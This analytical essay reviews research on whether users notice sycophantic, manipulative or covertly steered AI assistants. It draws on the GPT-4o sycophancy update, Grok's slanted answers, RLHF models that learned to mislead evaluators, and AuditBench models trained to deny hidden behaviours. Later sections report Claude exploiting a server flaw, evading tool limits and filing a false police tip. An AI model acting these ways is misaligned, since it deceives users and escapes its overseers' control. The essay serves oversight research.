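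Flattery is also hard to check. A user who asks whether they were too harsh with their sister can't look up the answer the way they could look up a book's price. The motive is also unclear, since a kind remark may be flattery, politeness or a sincere judgement. Half of Shi's participants missed excessive flattery even with a neutral reply beside it.

Suppose two flatmates argue about cleaning, and each asks the same assistant who is right. It tells each of them that their frustration is justified and the other should apologize. Someone who read both answers could see that the assistant was flattering both flatmates, but each of them sees only one answer, and the quarrel makes them less likely to compare.

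Some users have found ways to make this comparison. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' comments about ChatGPT. One person had posed as somebody else to test it, another recommended checking several sources, and others noticed that its answer changed with how they framed the question. These are sensible tests, and a user could ask about the quarrel from the flatmate's point of view in under a minute. However, people who write about an assistant's flattery already suspect it, so their comments can't show how many users would think of running such tests.

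Very obvious flattery is easier to recognize. In 2025, many users complained about an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. In the four studies behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), models told to be highly sycophantic scored higher on all three parts of a questionnaire about flattery. People tended to view excitement favourably, but not obsequiousness (grovelling).

The tone that makes flattery noticeable may not be what makes it harmful. Cheng and colleagues also made some replies warm and casual and others more machine-like, and found no significant difference in how much the two styles affected people's views of their own conduct. A developer could respond to complaints by removing the compliments and exclamation marks while the assistant kept telling people they were right. Users would then find the flattery harder to notice, but this evidence suggests it would influence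 them about as much.

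## Do labels, warnings and monitoring tools help?

A label or warning can help people notice an attempt to influence them, resist it, or both. The label on ExxonMobil's paid article helped readers recognize the ad but didn't detectably change what they believed. Conversely, a warning could make someone turn down a recommendation without working out what was wrong with it.

Both aims matter for user oversight, which needs users to report problems as well as avoid them.

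### Clearer labels on ads

The FTC's *An Exploration of Consumers’ Advertising Recognition in the Contexts of Search Engines* (2017) reports a test of improved labels that staff ran on 48 people in 2014 and 2015. They used eight sets of real web pages, four from search engines and four from media sites. For each set, about half the participants saw the original pages, and the others saw nearly identical pages with clearer labels. The changes were small. On Google's results page, staff changed the "Ad" icon from white on yellow to black on orange. On a lifestyle magazine's home page, they replaced "This post is presented by Subaru" with "Advertisement by Subaru" and moved the label from below the item to above it.

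Participants said what they were thinking as they looked at the pages, and nobody asked them about advertising until the last set. Coders judged from recordings whether each person had recognized each ad. Average recognition rose from about 47% with the original labels to about 68% with the improved ones, so people still gave no clear sign of recognizing the ad about a third of the time.

The real gain may be smaller than 21 points, at least for search ads. About three-quarters of the improvement for search ads came from a fall in cases the coders marked "unclear", so the better labels may partly have prompted people to say "that's an ad" about ads they would have recognized anyway. For native ads, the whole improvement came from fewer people missing them. The coders worked from screen recordings, so they could presumably also see which version each person had.

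The staff didn't test unpaid items, so we don't know how often participants would mistake them for ads. Some participants called any search result that promoted a company an "ad", whether or not anyone had paid for it. Such mistakes are less of a worry for labels than for general warnings, because the clearer labels appeared only on the ads.

People failed to recognize ads with improved labels for different reasons. Seven of the eight people who failed to recognize the Subaru item apparently never looked at its label, which was above a picture of the car rather than above the headline. But most of those who failed to recognize a *Chicago Tribune* piece promoting a hair-replacement salon had looked at its "Paid Post" label. Wojdynski and Evans found both problems with paid articles too.

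The original version of a page promoting a home security system had no disclosure, but a substantial majority of participants recognized it as advertising once they began reading. They had found the link on *Time*, but the page was on a separate site that did not look like *Time*. People can evidently recognize advertising from its content when it is poorly disguised.

Labels can also change what people do. Edelman and Gilchrist (*Advertising Disclosures*, 2012) asked people to research mattresses and cancer treatments in a browser window that showed live search results. The researchers secretly changed the ad labels for a random subset of participants. People who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked 25% fewer ads than those who saw "Sponsored link" and 27% fewer than those who saw "Ad". The effect was strongest in commercial searches and among people with little education or online experience.

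Google had recently replaced "Sponsored links" with "Ads", but Edelman and Gilchrist found no clear difference between the two labels. The new wording was plainer, but the label took up only about a quarter of the old one's area on the screen, so any gain in clarity may have been offset by lower visibility.

These results seem to conflict with Sahni and Nair's finding that subtle restaurant ads worked no better than prominently labelled ones, but Edelman and Gilchrist measured clicks, and the restaurant ads worked largely without them. Fewer clicks also don't prove that people chose better, since some of the ads they avoided may have been useful. In *Labels and Disclosures in Search Advertising with Duncan Gilchrist*, Edelman discloses consulting for companies that compete with Google, a potential conflict of interest.

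### Do people discount what a label discloses?

Boerman and Van Reijmersdal's *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* reviewed 21 studies of disclosures. Few people noticed the disclosures, but those who did drew on their knowledge of persuasion tactics. Results were mixed on whether disclosures changed attitudes towards the brand. A 2020 paper by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, combined 57 data sets from 61 papers and found that disclosure lowered brand attitudes and credibility. Because most people overlook the label, single experiments can miss an average effect that pooling many studies can reveal.

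How much people trust sponsored content also depends on what they learn about the deal behind it. In *Effects of different sponsorship disclosure message types* (2020), readers found reviews that disclosed a free product as acceptable as reviews with no disclosure, but had less trust in reviewers who disclosed a payment or a sales commission. This makes sense if a free sample is a weaker incentive than a fee, though reviewers who want more free samples also have a reason to write favorable reviews.

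None of this shows whether people discount by the right amount. If a label makes someone like a shampoo slightly less, we can't tell whether they corrected too little or too much without knowing how good the shampoo is. A better test would use a question with a known answer.

### When disclosure makes the advice worse

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest helps the people being advised. Participants estimated how much money was in a jar of coins, and earned more for accuracy. Advisers who had a better view of the jar gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the participant's estimate was high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. These advisers exaggerated even more when participants were told about the incentive. Participants discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra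 exaggeration.

For example, suppose the jar holds $15. An adviser with a secret incentive suggests $19, and the participant, who can see that the jar isn't very full, settles on $17. If the incentive is disclosed, the adviser suggests $23. The participant notices and understands the disclosure and subtracts $5 instead of $2, but the resulting estimate of $18 is less accurate.

Advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They might also feel freer to exaggerate because the other person has been warned.

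*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that disclosure can backfire. It also cites Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), who found that disclosure can make people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. One possible reason is that refusing advice from someone who has just admitted a conflict of interest can look like an accusation.

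The coin experiment shows that disclosure can backfire, but not that it usually does. Its advisers were strangers with little reputation to protect. A financial adviser who wants clients to return has more reason to avoid slanting the advice, and clients can get a second opinion.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI assistants. Users presumably worry less about offending a chatbot than about offending a person. But if a company trained an assistant to sell products and users discounted its labelled recommendations, the training would tend to reward stronger sales pitches. The assistant could then learn to exaggerate to offset the discounting, even if it had nothing like a guilty conscience to relieve.

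### A cartoon dog that barks at manipulation

An assistant that covertly steers users won't label its own answers. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a separate tool that reads the conversation and warns the user. The tool appears as a cartoon dog beside the chat window and barks when it detects manipulation.

The 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a work presentation on social media. In 10 of its 28 turns, the chatbot followed instructions to manipulate them. It flattered them, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, introduced topics they hadn't asked about or encouraged something harmful, such as putting clients' names in the presentation. Participants could click an icon to flag any message they found manipulative. The researchers also recorded whether people followed the chatbot's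 suggestions.

A fifth of the participants had no help. Two groups read a briefing on the five types of manipulation beforehand, and one of these also practised writing a manipulative message. The other two groups had the barking dog, which displayed a warning with the suspected type of manipulation and a question to make them think. One group could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing.

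| Help | Manipulative turns flagged | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Across all five groups, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative turn. More people probably noticed something than flagged it, because flagging took a small effort and brought them no benefit. People with the barking dog had even less reason to flag a message, since the dog had often done so already. But reporting is the last step in user oversight, and most participants did not take it even with a button for it next to every message.

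The warnings that people could dismiss reduced the share of suggestions they followed by 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 28, with 30 people in each group). The other three kinds of help didn't differ significantly from no help after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

All four groups with help followed fewer suggestions than the group without, by an average of about 13 points, a combined difference too large to attribute easily to chance. The groups with help didn't differ clearly from one another, so the results don't show that only the dismissable warnings worked. They are good evidence that some kind of warning or briefing helps, but weak evidence about which kind is best.

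A suggestion can also be worth following even if it comes with flattery, as when a chatbot compliments someone's taste and then recommends a good museum. The clearest evidence of a benefit therefore comes from a choice between two hotels, where the chatbot favoured the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of those without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those with warnings they could dismiss. Only about 15 people and 4 people chose it, respectively, but the difference is large and the better choice was fairly obvious from the listings.

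Participants who received the dismissable warnings didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards. They rated its presence at 3.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.5 in the group with no help, even though each had received about 13 warnings. Perhaps they treated each warning as a reminder to reconsider the choice in front of them and didn't form a general view of the chatbot. A warning like this protects users but doesn't enable them to tell the developer what went wrong.

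### Telling people what the chatbot is after

DISARM, the tool that Smith and colleagues built, gives people more information than the barking dog. It highlights the manipulative phrase in a reply, names the tactic and explains what hidden aim it may serve.

The researchers tested DISARM on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had instructions to steer them towards something harmful without revealing this aim. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might nudge them towards risky decisions. About half the participants had DISARM, which interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative, and then tagged suspicious replies for the rest of the conversation.

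Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. After allowing for differences between topics, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was about 8 to 16 points.

On a seven-point scale, people with DISARM also rated the chatbot's advice as more biased than those without it did (5.6 against 4.3) and were less inclined to trust the chatbot's intentions (3.5 against 5.0). In this experiment, the warnings helped people both notice the bias and resist it.

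DISARM worked much better than the label and warning in Salvi's ebook experiment, which had no clear effect on what people chose. DISARM pointed to particular phrases and explained their purpose. Its users also had more reason to resist, because the hidden aim was harmful, whereas a sponsored novel may still be enjoyable. Smith and colleagues tested all of DISARM's features together, so they can't tell which ones caused the effect.

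The main difficulty is that DISARM got the information it gave people from the chatbot's plans. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that named the tactic it would use and the aim the tactic would serve. A tool on a real user's computer would have access only to the conversation.

Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier agreed with them barely more than expected by chance, scoring 0.01 to 0.11. The researchers gave up on this approach and say that a reliable classifier remains an open problem. The experiment therefore shows how much a warning can help when it draws on the manipulator's own plan, but ordinary users can't expect warnings that well informed.

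AI Watchdog did work from the text alone, but its task was easier. Its chatbot's manipulations were scripted and fairly blatant, and two human coders each agreed with the script about 95% of the time on whether a turn was manipulative. DISARM's chatbot chose its own tactics, and the researchers had made it subtler after people in an early trial noticed the manipulation without help.

A company that runs an assistant might be able to read the kind of plan that DISARM used. But as Smith and colleagues point out, someone with that information could stop a manipulative reply before it reached the user, so warning the user would be second best.

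Even with DISARM, users seldom confronted the chatbot about its motives. Of the 1,927 messages they sent, 4.6% did this, 28.4% argued with the content of the advice, and 40.5% showed no resistance. Many of the messages that showed no resistance may have been sent before any warning, because people sent about eight messages each and DISARM's first warning came after the third reply.

### Better judgement or just less trust?

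A warning that makes people ignore a manipulative chatbot is useful, but it does harm if it also makes them ignore good advice. Neither experiment clearly shows which happened.

Everyone in the DISARM experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so ignoring it was always the right response. With an honest assistant, a warning could cause harm by leading users to dismiss good advice, for example if it wrongly described a caution about a risky savings plan as fear-mongering. To measure this harm, researchers would need to put the same warnings on an honest chatbot's answers and see how much less people learned from them.

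Smith and colleagues do report one sign that distrust spread. Participants' trust in AI assistants in general fell during the study, with or without DISARM. Their belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among those who had used DISARM. However, the researchers measured this after revealing that the chatbot had manipulated everyone, so it is weak evidence of how DISARM would affect trust in everyday use.

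In the AI Watchdog experiment, the tool often gave warnings on honest turns. People with dismissable warnings each got about four on the 18 turns where the script called for no manipulation, almost a third of all the warnings they saw. Few of these can have been correct, since each human coder found manipulation in only 2% of the scripted honest turns they checked.

People also made choices after some of the honest turns. Those choices could show whether the warnings put them off good suggestions too, but the main results cover only the manipulative turns. At the end of the study, trust in AI didn't differ significantly between the five groups. That is mildly reassuring, though with 30 people per group the study could easily have missed a moderate drop.

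False warnings would be a much bigger problem in ordinary use, because manipulation would presumably be rarer than in an experiment where more than a third of the turns are scripted to be manipulative. In the two groups that saw warnings, AI Watchdog caught about 88% of the scripted manipulations and wrongly flagged about 22% of the other turns. If only 1 in 100 turns were manipulative, then out of 10,000 turns the tool would correctly flag 88 of the 100 manipulative ones, but would also flag about 2,180 of the 9,900 honest ones. About 96% of its warnings would be wrong, so users would have good reason to start ignoring them.

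Monitoring tools could also be used to manipulate users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that their tool changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation, and that a company with bad motives could use the same method. They recommend independent audits of both the tool and the chatbot. They also want these tools to run on the user's own device, because a tool that reads every conversation could identify which users are easiest to influence.

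### Can software find the ads?

Ads are an easier target for software than manipulation in general, because an ad has to promote something. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested whether ad detectors still work when advertisers change their style to avoid them. ("RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model looks up documents and uses them to write its answer, as AI search engines do.)

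The researchers trained several detectors on answers from AI search engines, including answers into which a language model had inserted ads. They then had models write new ads in four styles, each either open or covert and appealing to either reason or emotion. A covert ad might mention a product as one option among several. For some tests, they also used newer models to write the ads.

Changing the style of the ads hardly affected the best detector. It caught 99.8% of ads in the original style and 98.8% in the style it detected least well, where it missed 22 of 1,904. It wrongly flagged about 10 of 4,316 answers without ads. If 1 in 100 answers contained an ad, about four out of five of its warnings would be correct, compared with about one in 25 for AI Watchdog under the same assumption.

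Simpler detectors, which could run more easily on a phone, did much worse. One caught 91.4% of the original ads but only 43.0% of covert, rational ads written by newer models. In every comparison, covert ads were harder to detect than open ones, and detectors that had caught older models' ads often missed those from newer models. A company could therefore evade the simpler detectors by changing a prompt, and could keep trying new styles until one evaded the better detector too.

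The best detector's results are impressive, but they apply only to promotions that a model had added to an already complete answer. An assistant that writes its whole answer to promote a product may leave no separate passage for a detector to find, and Heineking and colleagues plan to test that next. A detector trained to find praise for a product could also miss criticism of rival products, such as the caveats that the chatbots in the ebook experiment attached to other books.

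Hidden aims are even harder for software to detect when the kind of aim isn't specified in advance. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) found in *Unknown Unknowns* that methods for detecting hidden intentions in AI systems can perform well in controlled tests but fail under more realistic, open-ended conditions.

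## When assistants have gone wrong in use, was it users who noticed?

Experiments can control exactly what a chatbot does, but most last only a few minutes and involve at most a few thousand people. Real assistants have hundreds of millions of users. Some are experts or very persistent, and users can share what they find, so together they might catch faults that most individuals miss.

The record of real faults overstates how often users notice them, because it leaves out faults that nobody found. Faults that companies found in their own logs are therefore especially useful, since they can show what users and bystanders missed.

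### The ChatGPT update that flattered everyone

OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user on the company's forum complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and gave an example in which the chatbot called someone "divine and chosen".

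OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and its automated evaluations generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. The users in the test seemed to like the update. The main warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off but didn't explicitly identify it as sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the good results, and it decided to release the update.

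User ratings probably also contributed to the fault. The update added a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It made several changes at once and calls this an early assessment, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

The fault became known quickly once everyone had the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. By 30 April, several journalists had contacted the programmer and blogger Simon Willison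 about the story (Willison, 2025). OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Users liked the update in the test and then exposed it within days. Both could happen because an A/B test measures average reactions, which can be favourable even if a minority find the flattery creepy. A public complaint needs only one annoyed person, and ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week. OpenAI's test also had no measure that could distinguish responses that helped users from those that made them feel good.

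Users also had an unusually good basis for comparison. The chatbot they used on Wednesday behaved differently by the weekend, so its earlier behavior gave them something like the neutral reply that helped Shi's participants recognize manipulation. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, but the milder sycophancy before then caused no comparable outcry. If the flattery had increased a little with each update over two years, users might never have noticed.

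They also couldn't see why it had happened. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback but didn't mention the testers' unease or the favourable A/B test. It disclosed both in its second account, on 2 May.

### Grok's political answers

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and it also replies publicly to posts on X, Musk's social network. Several times in 2025, users caught it favouring its owner or pushing a political topic.

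In February, people who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation saw in its displayed reasoning that it had instructions to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading it. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's earnings. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions.

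In July, users found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before giving its opinion on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI acknowledged this and changed the instructions within a week. In November, users shared answers in which Grok rated Musk fitter than the basketball star LeBron James. Musk said people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts.

The May fault was much easier to notice than the slant in Fisher's experiment, where a chatbot asked about a city budget gave relevant arguments for one side. Users didn't need to know anything about South Africa to see that it didn't belong in an answer about baseball.

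The faults were also repeatable, so anyone who doubted a screenshot could ask Grok a similar question to tell a real fault from a fluke or a fake. Repeatability matters because the hostile media effect makes complaints alone a poor guide to slant.

Sharing was also easy, because many of the answers were already public posts on X. In February and July, users could see Grok's displayed reasoning and searches, which gave them direct evidence of what was influencing the answer. People usually have to guess this.

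A company that wanted to quietly favour its owner could avoid all this by hiding the assistant's reasoning and slightly shifting the emphasis in private answers to relevant questions. The Grok cases are good evidence that users catch clumsy steering, but they don't show that users would catch this subtler steering.

### How users investigate together

Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) call this kind of joint investigation "everyday algorithm auditing". Typically, one person notices something odd and posts about it. Others try to reproduce it, then suggest and test explanations, and sometimes the company fixes the problem. Shen and colleagues argue that users can find faults that formal audits miss, even if they know little about how the system works.

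One of their examples is the software that Twitter used to crop photos for previews. In September 2020, a white user noticed that the preview of a picture of himself and a Black colleague showed only him. Other users then made tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and swapped the two men's positions to see whether the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter had tested the software for racial bias before release and found none.

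Twitter's later analysis did find a modest departure from equal treatment, about 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. A bias that small is nearly impossible to see in one's own photos. Users discovered it because many ran deliberate comparisons, although the most widely shared examples made the bias look much stronger than it was. Twitter largely stopped cropping photos automatically.

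Some hotel guests noticed a different kind of fault, inflated ratings. Eslami and colleagues (2017) compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three websites and found that one site's system inflated scores by up to 37%, mainly for low- to medium-quality hotels. They also found reviews by 162 people who had discovered the inflation for themselves. A guest who meant to give a terrible score and then saw a mediocre one displayed had an obvious reason to be suspicious. Presumably many others used the same system without noticing, or at least without writing about it.

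In both cases, people could compare the result with what it should have been. An assistant's users can do this for some faults, but private conversations are harder to reproduce than photo crops. Two people who ask for advice about a divorce will describe different marriages, and the assistant may have stored different information about each of them.

### Harmful conversations that users liked

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic-led study, used Claude models to examine 1.5 million private conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. The researchers were looking for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements or let the assistant make important personal choices for them. They call such conversations potentially disempowering.

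Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In some of these, people said a conspiracy was stalking them, and Claude told them they were right. Milder problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had moderate or severe potential for a problem of some kind.

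Sharma and colleagues looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations with signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. But conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values, or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs, were rated well below average.

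The way the researchers identified these cases explains part of why users seem to notice bad advice but not false beliefs. They often recognized harmful actions by the user's regret, as when someone sent a message that Claude had drafted and then told Claude it "wasn't me". Users who say that are more likely to press thumbs-down. Similarly, a sign of having adopted a false belief might be a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", and users who are grateful are more likely to press thumbs-up.

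The finding about potential harm has less of this problem, because the models could flag a conversation without any sign of how the user felt afterwards. It is still only an association. People choose which conversations to rate, we don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, and some may have been right to trust the advice. But if users generally found these conversations objectionable, we'd expect their ratings to be lower, and they were higher.

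Users who noticed that something had gone wrong often told the assistant, which isn't the same as reporting it to the developer. Signs of a harmful action appeared in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 270. Sharma and colleagues point out that the true number is probably higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. In this study, the developer learned about the pattern by analysing conversations in bulk. Judged by ratings alone, these conversations would have looked better than average.

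### When training rewards approval

Ratings can also make an assistant's mistakes harder to notice if its developer trains it to earn approval. An earlier experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), showed how. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training that rewards a model for answers people approve of.)

The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a computer program. People then judged whether the model's answer was right, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The researchers compared judgements of each model before and after training:

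| Task | Rise in answers approved | Evaluators' error rate before training | Evaluators' error rate after training | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

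The models' answers hardly became more accurate, but people approved of them more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up being wrong more than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple checks people usually ran, even when it failed more difficult ones.

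The models learned to deceive people without being told to, because they were rewarded for approval and a convincing wrong answer received the same reward as a correct one. For programming, the researchers approximated approval by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose those tests because their evaluators tended to write simple tests themselves.

Evaluators had three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), far more than most people can read in that time, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With an hour, they would probably have done better. But they knew that the answers might be wrong, and they were being paid to check them, which few users are.

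The models were also tiny by current standards, and developers now use many training signals besides approval, so the exact percentages don't apply to today's assistants. But the ChatGPT update involved a commercial model and a reward based on real users' ratings, which suggests that the basic problem remains.

Newer evidence is more mixed. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and so can be used to train an assistant. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the best answers. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. That is better than raw thumbs-up ratings would lead us to expect, but it means that training with this preference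 model wouldn't correct the problem either.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether the ratings measure stable preferences. People often make up an opinion when asked for one, and may answer differently the next time. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, but if the verdict depends so much on whose ratings count, a developer can't safely treat a high rating as a sign that users checked an answer and found nothing wrong.

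### A false tip in the spam folder

Some faults affect people who aren't using an assistant. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action that Claude took during testing or internal use. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

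The best-documented incident happened on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, Claude filled in and submitted the tip form as if it might have information about the killing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

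Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). The police looked for the tip only after that, and found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

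The spam filter prevented harm, but it also kept anyone from noticing the mistake. Even if a detective had read the tip, it might have looked like any other false lead from the public. Only Anthropic had the information needed to recognize it as an AI system's mistake.

Companies can miss much more serious intrusions. According to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had hacked three companies during its tests, and two of them hadn't noticed. Those companies had a strong interest in noticing, but attackers of any kind try to avoid detection. The failure may therefore reflect the companies' security more than anything particular to AI.

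No customer was involved in any of these incidents, so they don't show that customers fail to notice such behaviour. In the Philadelphia case, Claude chose the task itself, and no user could have looked at the form and objected. A person who had asked Claude to do something on the site might well have stopped it, if they were watching. Anthropic had a complete record in its logs of what its model had done, and still took ten weeks to find the tip.

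## How far can users be relied on to catch a misaligned assistant?

User oversight can work even if the typical user isn't observant. Suppose a fault affects a million people, and each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing and reporting it. The developer can expect about 100 reports and will almost certainly get at least one. This is the best argument for relying on users, and experiments in which most people noticed nothing don't refute it.

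As a group, users also ask about far more subjects than any testing team would think of. They can switch to another assistant too, so a company has a reason to prevent misbehaviour even if only a few customers would ever catch it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in February 2026, after Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial mocking ads that interrupt personal conversations with a chatbot. He replied that OpenAI would never run such ads: "We are not stupid, and we know our users would reject that" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam Altman's skin*).

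Customers might plausibly leave over ads that interrupt a conversation. Participants in Tang's study objected when a chatbot put a plug for a design program in a cover letter. But customers won't leave over steering they don't recognize. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the ebook experiment, people rated the experience 4.16 out of 5 on average whether their chatbot pushed sponsored books or described every book neutrally.

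Shen and colleagues, who study audits by users, argue more modestly that users can find faults that formal audits miss. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) also argues for collecting individual reports, but adds that someone has to combine them before anyone can act on them. Most earlier work on user-driven audits consisted of small case studies, and the researchers had trouble interpreting the feedback and getting anything done about it.

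### The argument from advertising and media research

The research on ads and slanted news suggests an argument against user oversight:

1. Most people don't recognize disguised persuasion unless something prompts them to look for it.
2. A misaligned assistant's behaviour would be at least as hard to recognize.
3. Most people who do recognize it won't report it.
4. Nobody can pick out the few correct reports from the many mistaken ones.

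If all of this is true, users will rarely catch a misaligned assistant.

There is strong evidence that people miss disguised persuasion. Only 9% of readers recognized a labelled paid article in Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, and 22% of people reported bias when a chatbot openly pushed sponsored books. People mostly did better when researchers told them what to look for or showed them a neutral version. But these results do little to show whether users can be relied on to catch a misaligned assistant, because the case for user oversight already assumes that most people will notice nothing.

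There is less evidence on reporting, but it supports the same conclusion. In the AI Watchdog experiment, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages, even though each message had a button beside it for doing so. But again, a service with hundreds of millions of users can still get enough reports even if most potential reports are never made.

Having many users doesn't help if they all miss the fault for the same reason. The 1 in 10,000 chance in the opening example depends on some users being able to notice the fault, such as a few who happen to know the subject well. If an assistant leaves out a fact that none of its users know, having a million users makes the omission no more likely to be noticed than having one.

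So the argument depends mainly on whether an assistant's misbehaviour is as hard to recognize as an ad, and on whether anyone can use the reports that do come in.

### How much an assistant is like an ad

Much of what makes ads hard to recognize applies to assistants too. People use an assistant to get something done, and Campbell and Kirmani found that busy customers were worse than onlookers at inferring a salesperson's motive. Users normally see one answer, with no neutral version to compare it to. Most of the help they get is good, so they have little reason to be suspicious.

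In the experiments, a researcher chose the bias and usually instructed the model to pursue it. An assistant that picked up a bad aim by accident would have no such instructions and might be clumsier, as ChatGPT was when it began flattering users in April 2025. But developers fix the faults that they or their users notice, so the remaining faults will tend to be hard to notice.

Users can also question an assistant, which they can't do with a newspaper ad, and this sometimes reveals a problem. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The models often confessed when asked directly. Training them not to confess made confessions much rarer but left the behaviours in place, so a denial is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A confession isn't proof of a fault either,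 since the models often admitted to faults they didn't have when the researchers altered their internal activity to make them more honest.

Asking a second assistant is a better check, provided it doesn't have the same fault. If the first assistant is promoting a sponsored product, the second probably isn't, because two companies are unlikely to have sold the same placement. Flattery is more likely to be shared, since any developer that rewards its assistant for pleasing users may end up with one that flatters them.

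People may become more careful with experience. Salvi and colleagues expect more people to recognize AI persuasion as they learn that it happens. But if a chatbot steers someone towards a novel and the novel is decent, they get no sign that they were steered, so they can't learn from the experience.

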